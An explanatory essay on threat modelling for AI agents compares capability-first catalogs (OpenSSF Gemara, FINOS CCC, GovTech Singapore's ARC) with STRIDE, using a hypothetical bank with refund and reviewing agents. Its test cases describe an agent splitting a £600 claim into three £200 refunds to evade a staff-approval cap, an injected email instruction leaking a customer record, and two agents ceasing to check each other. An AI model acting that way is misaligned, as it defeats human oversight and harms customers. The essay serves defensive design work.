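# Threat modelling for AI services: starting from product capabilities, from attackers or from harms

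## Threat modelling, AI agents and the example used throughout

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system while its builders can still do something about it. Software companies made it routine in the early 2000s, and people now apply it to web standards, medical devices, cloud services and AI products. The resulting document, the threat model, lists threats and pairs them with safeguards. Practitioners disagree about whether to start the list from what the product can do, how its parts fit together, who might attack it, or which harms it must not cause. The disagreement matters more now that companies connect AI models to email, customer records and money, because a model with that access may do things nobody thought to list.

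### What a threat model contains

Fifteen practitioners published the Threat Modeling Manifesto in 2020. Its page *What is threat modeling?* reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

The answer to the first question is usually a diagram of the system's components and the data that flows between them. The most important things on it are assets and trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as something of value that needs protection, which can be as intangible as customer trust. A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses it may need checking before anything acts on it. For a bank, customer records are an asset,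 and the inbox for customer email sits on a trust boundary because anyone can write to it.

The next step is to describe each threat. Microsoft wants the description to cover who exploits the weakness, what has to be true beforehand, what that person does, and how this affects assets and users. The team then chooses a response. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, lists four: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. A control is a safeguard that prevents, limits or detects a threat. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, adds a list of assumptions that the team can recheck when conditions change.

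Much of this work repeats itself from one product to the next, and so some organisations publish control catalogs. A control catalog, by the definition in OpenSSF's *Gemara Lexicon*, is a version-controlled document of controls for a specific technology, which may also contain the threats that explain them. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, and Gemara is its scheme for writing such documents in a form that software can process.)

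Shostack & Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* distinguishes threat modelling, which identifies what can go wrong, from risk management, which decides on the trade-offs. People therefore will not consider a threat missing from the threat model when they decide how much risk to run.

Sources disagree on whether a threat needs an attacker. The same beginner's guide ties "what can go wrong" to malicious actors. OWASP also counts incidental events, such as a storage device failing, and OpenSSF holds that some threats are inherent in what the software can do. The wide sense is the useful one for AI agents, where a threat is a specific way in which a system could cause or suffer damage, with or without an attacker. The narrow sense would exclude two of the three test cases below before any method was applied.

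"Threat model" has two meanings, which causes confusion, especially in AI research. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a magazine column from his years at Microsoft, Adam Shostack points out that "What's your threat model?" is a different question from "Have you threat modeled that component?" The first is about which dangers someone has decided to care about, and the second is about whether anyone has analysed a design. Academic papers on AI security mostly use the term in a version of the first sense, narrowed to the attacker's knowledge and access. For instance, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who can inspect the model's internals, from a black-box attacker, who sees only inputs and outputs, with a grey-box attacker in between.

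Researchers make very similar assumptions about that attacker. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found 77 papers on threats to agents that specify the attacker's access. In 51.9% of them the attacker can only send queries to the model, and in another 27.3% the attacker needs no access to the model at all. The survey concludes that the literature has a single dominant threat model, an outsider without special privileges who wants to make the agent take unauthorised actions or leak data. These papers are good evidence that outsiders can compromise agents with little effort, but they don't show what agents do when no outsider is involved, because they assume an attacker from the start.

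### Where the list starts

The usual division of methods by starting point is Shostack's, which the column illustrates with a house. An asset-driven modeller starts with the jewellery and family photographs and asks how someone might get at them. An attacker-driven modeller starts with burglars, and a design-driven modeller starts with the walls, the picture window and the easily climbed tree. Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* uses the same division but calls the approaches asset-focused, attacker-focused and system-focused.

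Shostack favours starting from the design, because everyone in software can draw a diagram on a whiteboard, whereas he finds it "less clear" that thinking like an attacker is a reproducible process that people can learn. He thinks starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He still preferred starting from the design about twelve years later, in SE Radio's *Adam Shostack on Threat Modeling* (2020). But Microsoft's own guidance on design review gives more weight to thinking like an attacker. It recommends STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat to run against each element of a diagram, but warns that the checklist may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. The dispute is partly about staffing, since a checklist gives a beginner something to work through, but an expert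 who can think like an attacker may find more, if the team has one.

Four starting points are in use for AI services today, and they line up only roughly with the older three.

Design-first modelling is another name for Shostack's design-driven approach. Attacker-first modelling continues the attacker-driven approach, but it can now draw on public catalogues of what real attackers have done, such as MITRE's ATT&CK. Shostack could only suggest writing out a small standard set of imagined adversaries.

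Harm-first modelling is related to the asset-driven approach, since both begin with what must not be lost. An asset list, however, normally leads the team to ask how an attacker might compromise each item. Shostack defines digital assets as things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. The draft NIST *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) takes this asset-driven approach and models attack and defence for selected data within a system. Hazard analysis, the harm-first method from safety engineering, begins with an outcome such as "a customer loses money" and leaves open who or what causes it. W3C's approach is somewhere between the two. It includes a step, inspired by Microsoft's work on modelling harms, in which the team asks how the technology could hurt its users and people who never use it.

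Capability-first modelling does not clearly derive from any of the three approaches. It is closest to the design-driven approach, since both start by describing the product, but they describe different things about it. The OpenSSF threat assessment guide uses a house as its example, as Shostack does, but it does not list walls or windows. Its first step is to write down what the house can do, such as "allow entry/exit" and "store belongings". The modeller then asks how each function could go wrong. In the data format, every threat must link to at least one capability, while naming an actor is optional. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes its Common Cloud Controls catalogs in this format.

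A team using any of the four can borrow from the others, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends several representations of a system on the grounds that no single view is ideal. In practice, though, a team has limited time, and the first list it makes tends to shape the work that follows.

### Agents, tools, memory and injected instructions

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges that the word has no agreed definition and relies on a few properties instead. One of these, underspecification, means that the system can reach a goal without being told precisely how, which matters a great deal for threat modelling. Another is that the system's actions affect the world with little or no human involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues,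 2026) likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their power to act.

Agents act through tools, which are programs or services that the model can call, such as a search engine or a payment system. Without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands" (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes or past exchanges that they consult in later work. If an agent saves a false note, it can make a wrong payment days later because of it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a scheme that divides an agent into perception, reasoning, action and memory and shows how failures spread from one to the next.

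The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called a server offers the agent functions to execute, which the specification calls tools, and data to read, which it calls resources. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits have passed 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. As a result, giving an agent a new tool has become a small job, so a threat model that was accurate in spring may no longer match the product by autumn.

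Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is indirect when the outsider has no access to the system and plants the text in something the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands through a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises limiting the damage. A model should not have access to privileged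 tools while it is processing email from strangers. A customer-service agent whose job is to answer email and pay refunds breaks this rule.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Cloud security and AI safety use the word "capability" differently. OpenSSF uses it for a technology's intended functions, such as pulling a file from a registry or keeping old versions. These are product capabilities, and somebody built each one and can list it. Bengio and colleagues use the word for what a model proves able to do, whether or not anyone intended it or any product offers it. They call for harder evaluations of cyber capabilities, for example, and worry that test results may understate a model's harmful capabilities if the model recognises the test. "Model ability" is a less ambiguous name for this second meaning.

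Product capabilities and model abilities can exist without each other. A bank may deploy a model that can write malicious code in a product that cannot run code. It may also sell a service whose description says only "issues refunds", built on a model that can notice how a limit on refunds works and plan around it. A capability-first threat model starts from product capabilities, so it includes model abilities only if somebody adds them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* quotes a passage from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that lists threat modelling and capability evaluations as separate practices, so a team that has done one has not necessarily done the other.

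### Emergent behaviour

The hardest behaviour to capture in any list is emergent behaviour, which appears in the running system but not in any description of its separate parts. It comes in three kinds. An agent may choose its own means to a goal, which underspecification makes almost certain. Permitted actions may combine into something that nobody meant to permit. Agents may also affect one another so that the group behaves in a way that no member would alone.

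This is wider than the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), where emergent behaviours are those shown by an entity made of several interacting parts but not by any part on its own. Its example is a termite colony, which can usefully be described as having the goal of building a mound, although a single termite cannot. The definition covers effects between agents well, but it leaves out a single agent that finds an unexpected route to its goal, which a bank has as much reason to worry about.

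Emergent behaviours can be foreseeable, and once somebody has thought of one, it can go on a list like any other threat. But reading the specification of each part, however carefully, will not bring these behaviours to mind.

### The bank's two agents

Suppose a bank runs a service agent that can read customer records, read incoming email, search the web, send email and issue refunds of up to £200 each. The cap is there because the bank wants a member of staff to decide on anything larger. A second agent reviews the refunds and can return one with a correction, which the service agent is supposed to check before it pays. Both agents keep notes from one case to the next. Three behaviours serve as tests:

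- (a) A customer claims £600. To finish its task, the service agent pays the claim as three refunds of £200.
- (b) An email contains a hidden instruction, and the service agent follows it and sends a customer's record to an outside address.
- (c) Over several months the two agents come to approve each other's work without checking it.

In behaviour (a), the agent itself chooses the means. No attacker is involved, the customer may well be owed the money, and each payment is within the limit, but the bank has lost the human decision that the limit was there to secure. Behaviour (a) is also a combination of permitted actions, though an odd one, because the agent takes the same action three times. Behaviour (b) is a clearer combination, because the agent is supposed to read email, read records and send email, and the leak needs all three. It is also the only test with an attacker, and it fits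 the dominant threat model in the research literature almost exactly. Behaviour (c) is an effect between agents. Each has a record of the other being right and some reason to leave the checking to its partner, and the problem can occur without any single message or payment looking wrong.

Each method is judged on whether it lists (a), (b) and (c), and at which step. The step matters because, with hindsight, almost any heading can be read as covering the three behaviours. For example, "Misuse of refunds" would include (a) but wouldn't help anyone prevent it. A method deserves credit only if one of its own instructions would lead a competent team that had never heard of the behaviour to describe it specifically enough to choose a control.

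## Starting from what the product can do

Capability-first threat modelling starts from a list of what a product can do. When a bank buys a new cloud service, the vendor's documentation provides that list. Nobody can provide an equally good list of what attackers will do with the service, because most attackers have not tried yet. The most developed version of this approach is Gemara, the OpenSSF scheme behind the FINOS Common Cloud Controls (CCC). GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has built another version for AI agents.

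### How Gemara builds a catalog

*Gemara*, a 2026 OpenSSF white paper by Eddie Knight and Jennifer Power, sorts technology governance into seven layers, from general guidance at the bottom to audits at the top. Threats and controls make up the second layer. An organisation weighs likelihood and cost and decides which risks to run only in the third layer, so two banks with very different appetites for risk can share a catalog of threats and controls.

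Knight and Power define a capability as a feature or function of a system. They regard capabilities as the main part of the attack surface, which is everything about a system that offers an attacker a way in. According to OpenSSF's threat assessment guide, any function built for one purpose may also serve another. The guide's main example is a tool that manages containers, each of which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The tool starts each container from a template called an image. It fetches the image from an online store, called a registry, using a label, or tag, such as "latest" or "v1.0".

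The modeller first looks for the tool's capabilities in CCC Core, FINOS's set of reusable general definitions, and finds two that fit. FINOS's *Capabilities* describes Active Ingestion as a running service's ability to request data, inputs or commands from another service, which the tool does each time it fetches an image. Resource Versioning fits because tags identify versions. The modeller imports both and then adds Image Retrieval by Tag, a capability that CCC Core lacks. The new capability's description mentions that tags are mutable, so the same tag may lead to different images at different times.

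The modeller then identifies threats, again looking for existing ones first. CCC Core already links a threat called "Older Resource Versions are Used" to Resource Versioning. This threat applies because a tag may lead to an outdated image with known flaws. The modeller then writes a new threat, in which an attacker replaces the image behind a legitimate tag with a malicious one. The tool runs the malicious image because it requested the image by tag rather than by digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. The entry for this threat links to all three capabilities.

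The walk-through stops there, but an obvious control is to make the tool fetch images by digest. The word "mutable" reveals the threat, and it was in the description of the capability before the modeller had considered any attacker. This example shows the method at its best, but it also shows how much depends on the wording, since a modeller who had written only "retrieves images" would have had much less information to work from.

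The data format reflects the same priorities. A threat must link to a capability but need not name an actor. OpenSSF's *ThreatCatalog*, the current definition of the format, also makes "vectors" optional. A vector is a general way for things to go wrong. The white paper's example is the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK, but its definition also covers paths by which neglect leads to a bad outcome. If a team does name an actor, OpenSSF's lexicon allows it to be a machine or an insider. A bank could therefore enter its own AI agent as the actor, or leave the field empty because the threat is inherent in the capability, as when a tool that deletes files could delete the wrong ones by accident.

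A program can check a finished file against the format, and it will reject a threat that has no capabilities field. This rule keeps vague worries out of the catalog, but it also keeps out any threat that arises from no listed capability until somebody adds a capability for it. The check also cannot detect missing threats, so a file with a single threat would pass. The definition of a threat as an opportunity for negative impact "to the organization" is another limit, because a customer's loss counts only if the bank also counts it as its own.

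The last part of the catalog is its controls. Each has an objective and one or more assessment requirements, conditions that an evaluator can verify. OpenSSF's *Layer 2* notes that authors typically write these requirements as a "MUST condition". For example, under FINOS's AI control *Least Privilege for Plugins*, any external tool that a language model calls "MUST operate with the least privileges required for performing its intended functionality". Least privilege is an old security principle that a program should get only the access its job requires.

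The recommended order is capabilities, then threats, then controls, but OpenSSF's *Threats & Controls* acknowledges that organisations often work backwards, writing controls from experience and then adding threats to justify them. A finished catalog looks the same either way, so its links from capability to threat to control do not prove that anyone found the threats by studying the capabilities.

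### Why start with capabilities

The most persuasive argument for starting from capabilities is that a team can list them before the first attack, and even before launch. A catalogue of observed attacks is least useful when a technology is new, which is also when its buyers most want advice. Knight and Power mention AI as a field where people demanded guidance before anyone had fully assessed the technology. A team that started from capabilities would still have known that a model with access to email could send it, and could have asked what might go wrong.

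Capabilities also vary less between vendors than products do. Every large cloud provider sells storage with much the same function, though the names and settings differ. FINOS's *Use Cases* describes a bank whose developers propose an application that uses cloud storage and a managed database. The security team looks up the threats to each capability, retrieves the controls, and maps them to the bank's own policies. The team can repeat the process for another provider without starting again. FINOS adds that banks could save work on audits if cloud providers published evidence that they meet shared controls, because each bank would no longer have to assemble its own.

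Programs can check some requirements automatically, for example by reading a storage service's settings to see whether encryption is on. FINOS's *Advance Your Automated Governance* recommends making such checks a gate, so that a system that fails them never reaches customers. This works well for settings like encryption, which a bank with thousands of cloud resources could hardly check by hand. The least-privilege requirement is harder to automate. A program can compare a tool's permissions with a list of those it needs, but somebody has to write that list, and deciding what a refund tool needs takes judgement. FINOS's own example allows for this by having the security team request evidence for the controls that software cannot validate.

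Finally, a team can drop a control when the product no longer has the capability that made it necessary. Suppose the bank removes web search from its service agent. Malicious web pages are then no longer a threat to the agent, so the bank can remove the filter on web pages, and an auditor can follow the links from capability to threat to control to see why. Without such links, people tend to leave old controls in place because nobody remembers what they were for.

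This last advantage holds only while the catalog of capabilities is accurate. A developer who connects a new tool to an agent through MCP may not think to update the catalog. The new capability would then have no controls, because the bank relies on the catalog's links between capabilities and controls to decide which controls it needs and which it can confidently drop.

### From Citi's proposal to CCC

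CCC did not begin purely from product capabilities. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Formation of an Open Standard Project for Financial Services* (2023) credits the approach to Citi. More than 20 FINOS members took part at the start, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and Google Cloud. The banks wanted one set of controls that would hold across cloud providers, and hoped to reduce concentration risk, the danger of much of the financial system depending on a few cloud companies.

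Jon Meadows, who led cloud security at Citi, spoke of aligning controls with a "service-focused threat model". The project behind that phrase would expand on ATT&CK and on OSCAL, a format for machine-readable security controls from the US standards agency NIST. It would both catalogue common threat techniques, as an attacker-first modeller would, and draw data flow diagrams for each service, as a design-first modeller would.

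FINOS's public project records show a meeting titled "Engage with MITRE" in December 2023. In May 2024 Eddie Knight, who later co-wrote the Gemara white paper, proposed refining what the project meant by "taxonomy". The first two catalogs became official releases on 23 January 2025, according to a message that FINOS's executive director forwarded to the wider membership (Columbro, 2025). Knight managed the October 2025 release of CCC Core, which has 30 capabilities, 19 threats and 13 controls. *Core* still refers to ATT&CK and to a general list of cloud controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, but as something to map entries to.

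Gemara grew partly out of this work. An earlier model from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) had divided automated governance into policy, evaluation, enforcement and audit. CCC and a sister project for open-source software found this too coarse, and added two areas to separate general recommendations from objectives for a particular technology. This is why Gemara places attack techniques, such as those in ATT&CK, with the general material in its first layer. A threat belongs to the second layer, and is what happens when a technique meets a specific capability. According to the white paper, threats should still ideally draw on known vectors, but the format only makes the capability mandatory.

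Citi is still interested in attackers. In January 2026, MITRE (2026) published a mapping between the Cloud Security Alliance's controls and ATT&CK, with Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase among its partners. A bank can plausibly want both a catalog organised by capability for its engineers and a separate check that the controls address real attacks.

Other organisations have since adopted the format. CNCF's *Cloud Native Security Controls Catalog* (2026) now uses Gemara's schemas so that tools built for CCC can read it. The content came from two older CNCF security papers, whose controls CNCF sorted into new families. This is a sensible way to publish controls, but it differs from deriving them from capabilities, so the spread of Gemara's format is weak evidence that its method has spread.

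### What the generative AI catalog contains

CCC has a catalog for generative AI platforms, the services through which cloud providers rent out AI models. In August 2026, FINOS's *Generative AI Platform* listed 39 capabilities, 23 threats and 18 controls, all in a development version with no release number. Of the 39 capabilities, 14 come from CCC Core and 25 are specific to the AI catalog, according to FINOS's *CCC Generative AI Platform Capabilities*.

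The list of capabilities has hardly grown in a year. FINOS's *CCC Generative AI Platform* had 38 capabilities in December 2025, and the only addition since is Elastic Scaling, which concerns how a service adjusts its computing resources to demand. The numbers of threats and controls were the same in November 2026 as in December 2025, with 10 AI threats and 13 imported ones in FINOS's *Threats*, and 8 AI controls and 10 imported ones in FINOS's *CCC Generative AI Platform Controls*. FINOS did add cross-references, including some to Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of rules for detecting attacks on agents. But it added no capabilities to do with agents, even though the use of MCP grew fast in 2026, so the list may be stable only because nobody has kept it up to date.

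The AI capabilities vary widely in scope. Six of the 25 are choices of model type, such as text or image. Eight are settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Another six are forms of prompt. Tool use is a single entry, Plugin Integrations, which covers web search, running Python code and an external maths engine. This is a reasonable inventory for a platform sold to developers, because these are the options they see. The proportions are wrong for an agent, because the catalog distinguishes two penalties for repeated words but not tools that look something up from tools that pay out money.

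The number of threats per capability also varies. These are the figures for a selection of the AI capabilities in December 2025:

| Capability | Threats | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Content | 6 | Prompt injection, data poisoning, unreliable output, overreliance, unintended action by an agent, lack of explainability |
| Embedding Model Selection | 3 | Data poisoning, unreliable output, model tampering |
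| Content Moderation | 2 | Prompt injection, data poisoning |
| Plugin Integrations | 2 | Unreliable output, insecure plugin |
| Each of the eight settings | 1 | Unreliable output |
| Each of the six forms of prompt | 1 | Prompt injection |
| Multimodal Model Selection | 0 | None |
| Data Storage | 0 | None |

FINOS defines *Generate Content* as producing a response from a model, some settings and a prompt. Every generative AI product does this, so the six threats apply to the product as a whole, and ticking the capability doesn't help a team narrow them down. One of the six is that an agent takes an action nobody intended, which one would expect to find under tool use. *Plugin Integrations* has only two threats, and prompt injection is not among them, although web search is an obvious way for hidden instructions to reach a model. The catalog also doesn't import Active Ingestion, the capability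 of fetching data from elsewhere, which was so useful in the container example.

The zero for Multimodal Model Selection looks like a clerical error. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material, such as text and images, and somebody could tamper with it as easily as with any other model. FINOS's *Model Tampering* links the threat to the selection of text, code, embedding and image models, and then to image models twice more. The catalog's next two capabilities after image models are multimodal models and customisable models, so most likely somebody repeated the image row where those two belonged. By August 2026, the repeats had raised the count for image models from one to three. A bank that used only a multimodal model and followed the links would not find tampering on its list of threats.

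A similar slip does not explain the zero for Data Storage, the ability to retrieve earlier prompts and outputs from a session. Somebody might use it to read another customer's conversation, for example. Storage is also the catalog's closest match to an agent's memory.

The "Capability Mappings" column doesn't show how many capabilities each threat is linked to, because it reads 1 for every threat in the catalog. FINOS's individual entries list 12 capabilities for *Insecure / Unreliable Model Output*, nine for *Prompt Injection* and seven for *Data Poisoning*. The entry for *Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists four, but one of them appears twice. The column probably counts the catalogs that a threat refers to, not the entries within them. The column for external mappings seems to work the same way. In December 2025 it showed 4 for prompt injection, which had ten external references from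 four frameworks.

A high count is in any case a poor measure of danger, because some of the listed "capabilities" are safeguards, such as encryption, access control and content moderation. OpenSSF's *Gemara Schemas* describes capability catalogs as lists of what a technology offers for implementing controls, which explains why safeguards are included. But including them gives the links between threats and capabilities two meanings. Prompt injection is linked to accepting text because it exploits that ability, while its link to content moderation presumably means that it can defeat the moderation, or that moderation helps against it.

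The catalog supports the claim that a capability-first list can include threats without attackers. The best example is FINOS's *Model Version Drift*, in which a provider updates a model and a product that worked with the old version begins to fail. FINOS links this threat to Resource Versioning and answers it with version pinning, which keeps the customer on a version it has tested. The same capability also includes "Older Resource Versions are Used", a threat that pinning makes worse. A team is likely to notice this trade-off because both threats are under one heading, but might miss it if one were in a list of attacks and the other in a list of operational failures.

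### Singapore's framework for agents

GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework applies the idea to agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee) defines capabilities as the actions a system can take on its own with the tools and resources it has, and lists 13. Some are close to what a bank would write in a product description, such as Business Transactions, File and Data Management, and Internet and Search Access. Others, such as Planning and Goal Management, border on model abilities, since how well an agent plans depends mainly on the model inside it.

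They give three reasons for looking at capabilities. First, tools are a bad unit of analysis. Several products let an agent search the web, and one MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub lets it do many different things, so a rule for each tool would soon be out of date. Second, a system with more capabilities is riskier and should face more scrutiny, which leaves simple systems with less paperwork. Third, people without technical training find it easier to think about what a system does than about how it works. Their criticism of threat modelling in the security tradition, that it is very complex for developers with no training in it, is fair.

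GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* traces risks, which correspond roughly to threats in the wide sense, to three kinds of element: the components of an agent (the model, instructions, tools and memory), the design of the system around it, and the agent's capabilities. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks specific to a capability.

To write a risk, a team combines an element with a failure mode and a hazard. In the three failure modes, the agent itself fails through poor performance, unreliability or misalignment (pursuing something other than what its developers intended), an outsider manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The paper uses "hazard" to mean the resulting impact, such as a data breach or a service disruption, whereas safety engineers use the word for the dangerous state that comes before. One of the paper's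 examples combines Internet and Search Access with outside manipulation to give prompt injection through malicious websites. Another combines File and Data Management with agent failure to give an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries.

The formula improves on asking "what could go wrong?" because it makes a team consider, for every capability, that the agent may fail without any outside help. The authors acknowledge that it also produces many combinations that could not happen, and they suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. That is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it removes the combinations that nobody has seen yet, and predicting those was the main attraction of starting from capabilities.

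Each risk comes with recommended controls. For malicious websites, these include filtering for injected instructions and using structured search interfaces instead of copying whole pages. The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and addresses those that reach its thresholds. The paper illustrates this with two invented systems.

The Researcher searches the web and writes reports. It has three capabilities, and 38 risks in GovTech's draft register apply to it. The company in the example sets its thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 relevant risks and 17 controls. Prompt injection through websites is one of the 10, scoring 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

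The Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who cannot program. It has seven capabilities, including running code and managing systems, and 48 risks apply to it. The company is more cautious here and sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 risks. One is that the agent deletes database files. This risk scores 3 for impact because the application never leaves a test environment, and 4 for likelihood because a commercial coding agent had already done something similar.

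The procedure produces a manageable list, cutting 38 risks to 10 for one system and 48 to 25 for the other. The paper cannot establish that these are the right risks, because both systems are hypothetical and have no record of incidents to compare against. The difference between 10 and 25 comes from both the extra capabilities and the lower threshold, and the paper does not separate their effects.

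The totals indicate how many of the risks come from capabilities. Khoo and colleagues remark that the Vibe Coder has double the Researcher's capability risks. If that is exact, and the two have the same baseline risks from components and design, then the Researcher has 10 capability risks, the Vibe Coder has 20, and each has 28 baseline risks. Nearly three quarters of the Researcher's risks would then come from components and design, even though the framework is named after capabilities.

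The likelihood scores have the same problem as the rule about supporting evidence. Both examples score highly because similar things have already happened. A behaviour without precedent would presumably score low and might fall below the threshold even if a team had thought of it.

GovTech has since automated much of the process. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool in which a language model reads a system's description or code and preselects its capabilities. A register of machine-readable files then supplies the risks and controls, and people review each step. In a small internal pilot, participants rated the tool's accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. One participant found that the tool had missed a capability of his system. This kind of mistake is serious in this approach because the assessment then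 also omits the risks specific to that capability. Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, so the approach may soon have a much larger trial.

### Applying the method to the bank

Following Gemara, the bank first lists what its two agents can do. Some of these capabilities match entries in CCC Core. Web search is a form of Active Ingestion, and waiting for customers' emails is Passive Ingestion, which covers services that receive data. The bank has to write the rest itself, because the generative AI catalog has nothing about refunds.

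The leak in behaviour (b) is the easiest to find. When the team asks what could go wrong with reading email, it will find prompt injection in the catalog, with a note that the instructions may come from outside material. The team still has to work out what the injected instructions would achieve. The catalog's entry on sensitive information helps little, since it covers data that a model has memorised, not records that an agent looks up. But Gemara allows a threat to link to several capabilities, as the container example showed, and a competent team would soon connect reading email with reading records and sending email. ARC leads to the same threat by combining outside manipulation with the hazard of a data breach. With both methods, the team lists (b) when it attaches threats to capabilities, although the idea of prompt injection came from people who had studied attacks.

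The least-privilege requirement suggests restricting the email tool so that it sends a customer's data only to the address on that customer's file. The agent could still write to customers, and this would stop the leak even if the injection succeeded. FINOS's other relevant requirement, to check a model's output for sensitive data before passing it to a tool, would help less. The agent legitimately emails customers about their own accounts, so a filter that blocked all personal data would block much of its ordinary work.

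For the three refunds of £200 in behaviour (a), the result depends on how the bank words the capability. If the entry is "issues refunds", the likely threats are refunds to the wrong person and refunds for false claims. OpenSSF's lexicon calls for "highly specific descriptions of software behavior". A team following this might write "issues refunds of up to £200 each, with no limit on the number per claim", which would make the threat about as visible as the mutable tag was. The control would be for the payment tool to refuse any refund that takes the total refunded on a claim above £200 until a member of staff approves it.

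But the method doesn't require the team to write the longer description. The required fields are an identifier, a title, a description and a group, and none of them covers limits or the reasons for them. The reason for this limit, that a human decides on larger sums, is a fact about the bank rather than a capability of the product.

ARC does not help much. Its definition of Business Transactions refers to payments "within authorized limits", and all three refunds are within the limit. Its "agent failure" mode would prompt the team to imagine the agent making mistakes with money, but paying a customer the £600 he is owed does not look like a failure. Capability-first modelling can catch (a) if the modeller is careful, but it won't do so reliably.

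This approach misses behaviour (c), in which the two agents gradually stop checking each other's work. The team would probably list the threat that the reviewing agent approves a bad refund, and perhaps the threat that a false note later misleads one of the agents. Each is a single failure of one capability. The habit in (c) forms over months and belongs to neither agent's list. The nearest FINOS entry is *Model Overreliance*, which covers people or systems that accept a model's output without proper checks. A team might apply it to the two agents if somebody suggested it, but its only control is output filtering, and each approval would look normal to a filter. ARC comes somewhat closer, because its design elements include the arrangement of several agents and its hazards include errors that spread because nobody corrects them. But a team using its formula would look for an agent that fails,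 and in (c) both agents may be right nearly every time, which is why they stop checking.

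## Starting from the design: STRIDE and the threat lists for AI applications

Design-first threat modelling starts from a diagram of the system. A capability list for the bank would record that the service agent can send email, while a diagram would also show where the email can go and what else feeds into it. Analysts usually derive threats from such a diagram using STRIDE, a set of six threat categories from Microsoft. Several recent methods for AI applications extend STRIDE or are meant to replace it.

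### How STRIDE works

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The Threats To Our Products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team identify threats from the product's design before looking for mistakes in the code. For more than a decade the article circulated only inside the company. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* compares it with a study of smart cards that Adam Shostack and Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time. Shostack and Schneier worked as experts and presented their results, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg gave ordinary engineers a short set of categories for examining their own products.

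The article did not yet tie the categories to a diagram. By the time Shostack (2008) wrote *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, the company's method centred on data flow diagrams. These have four kinds of element, which are people and systems outside the team's control, running programs, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* suggests drawing the outside people and systems as boxes, programs as circles, data stores as drums and trust boundaries as dotted lines. The team brainstorms first, and applies STRIDE to each element when it gets stuck.

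Each category is the loss of a security property, and each applies to some kinds of element but not others:

| Category | Property lost | Where to look | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Outsiders, programs | A stranger writes to the agent as if he were a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Programs, stores, flows | Someone alters an agent's notes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Outsiders, programs | A customer denies receiving a refund and the bank cannot prove otherwise |
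| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Programs, stores, flows | A customer's record reaches an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | Programs, stores, flows | A flood of email uses up the agent's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Programs | A stranger gets the agent to do what only the bank may order |

This version is called STRIDE per element, and Microsoft's *STRIDE Chart* (2007) is a teaching aid for it. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues apply it to a sample database application in *Threat Modeling*. The security property that a threat violates helps the team choose a control. If information disclosure is possible at some element, the team needs a control that protects confidentiality, such as encryption or an access rule.

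A later variant, STRIDE per interaction, applies the categories to a sender, a message and a recipient together. It takes more effort but produces more specific threats, because "the service agent sends a customer's record to an unknown address" contains more information than "outgoing email".

### The bank as a diagram

The bank's diagram has three outside parties: people who write to the bank, websites, and the bank's own staff, who count as outsiders in such diagrams because they are not software. It also has three programs (the service agent, the reviewing agent and the payment system) and three stores (the customer records and each agent's notes).

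The service agent receives and sends email, sends search queries and receives web pages, reads customer records, and orders refunds from the payment system. It also passes refunds to the reviewing agent and receives corrections. Each agent writes notes and reads them back. Claims above £200 go to staff, who order those refunds themselves. That makes 14 flows. Trust boundaries separate the bank from its correspondents and the web, and the agents from the payment system.

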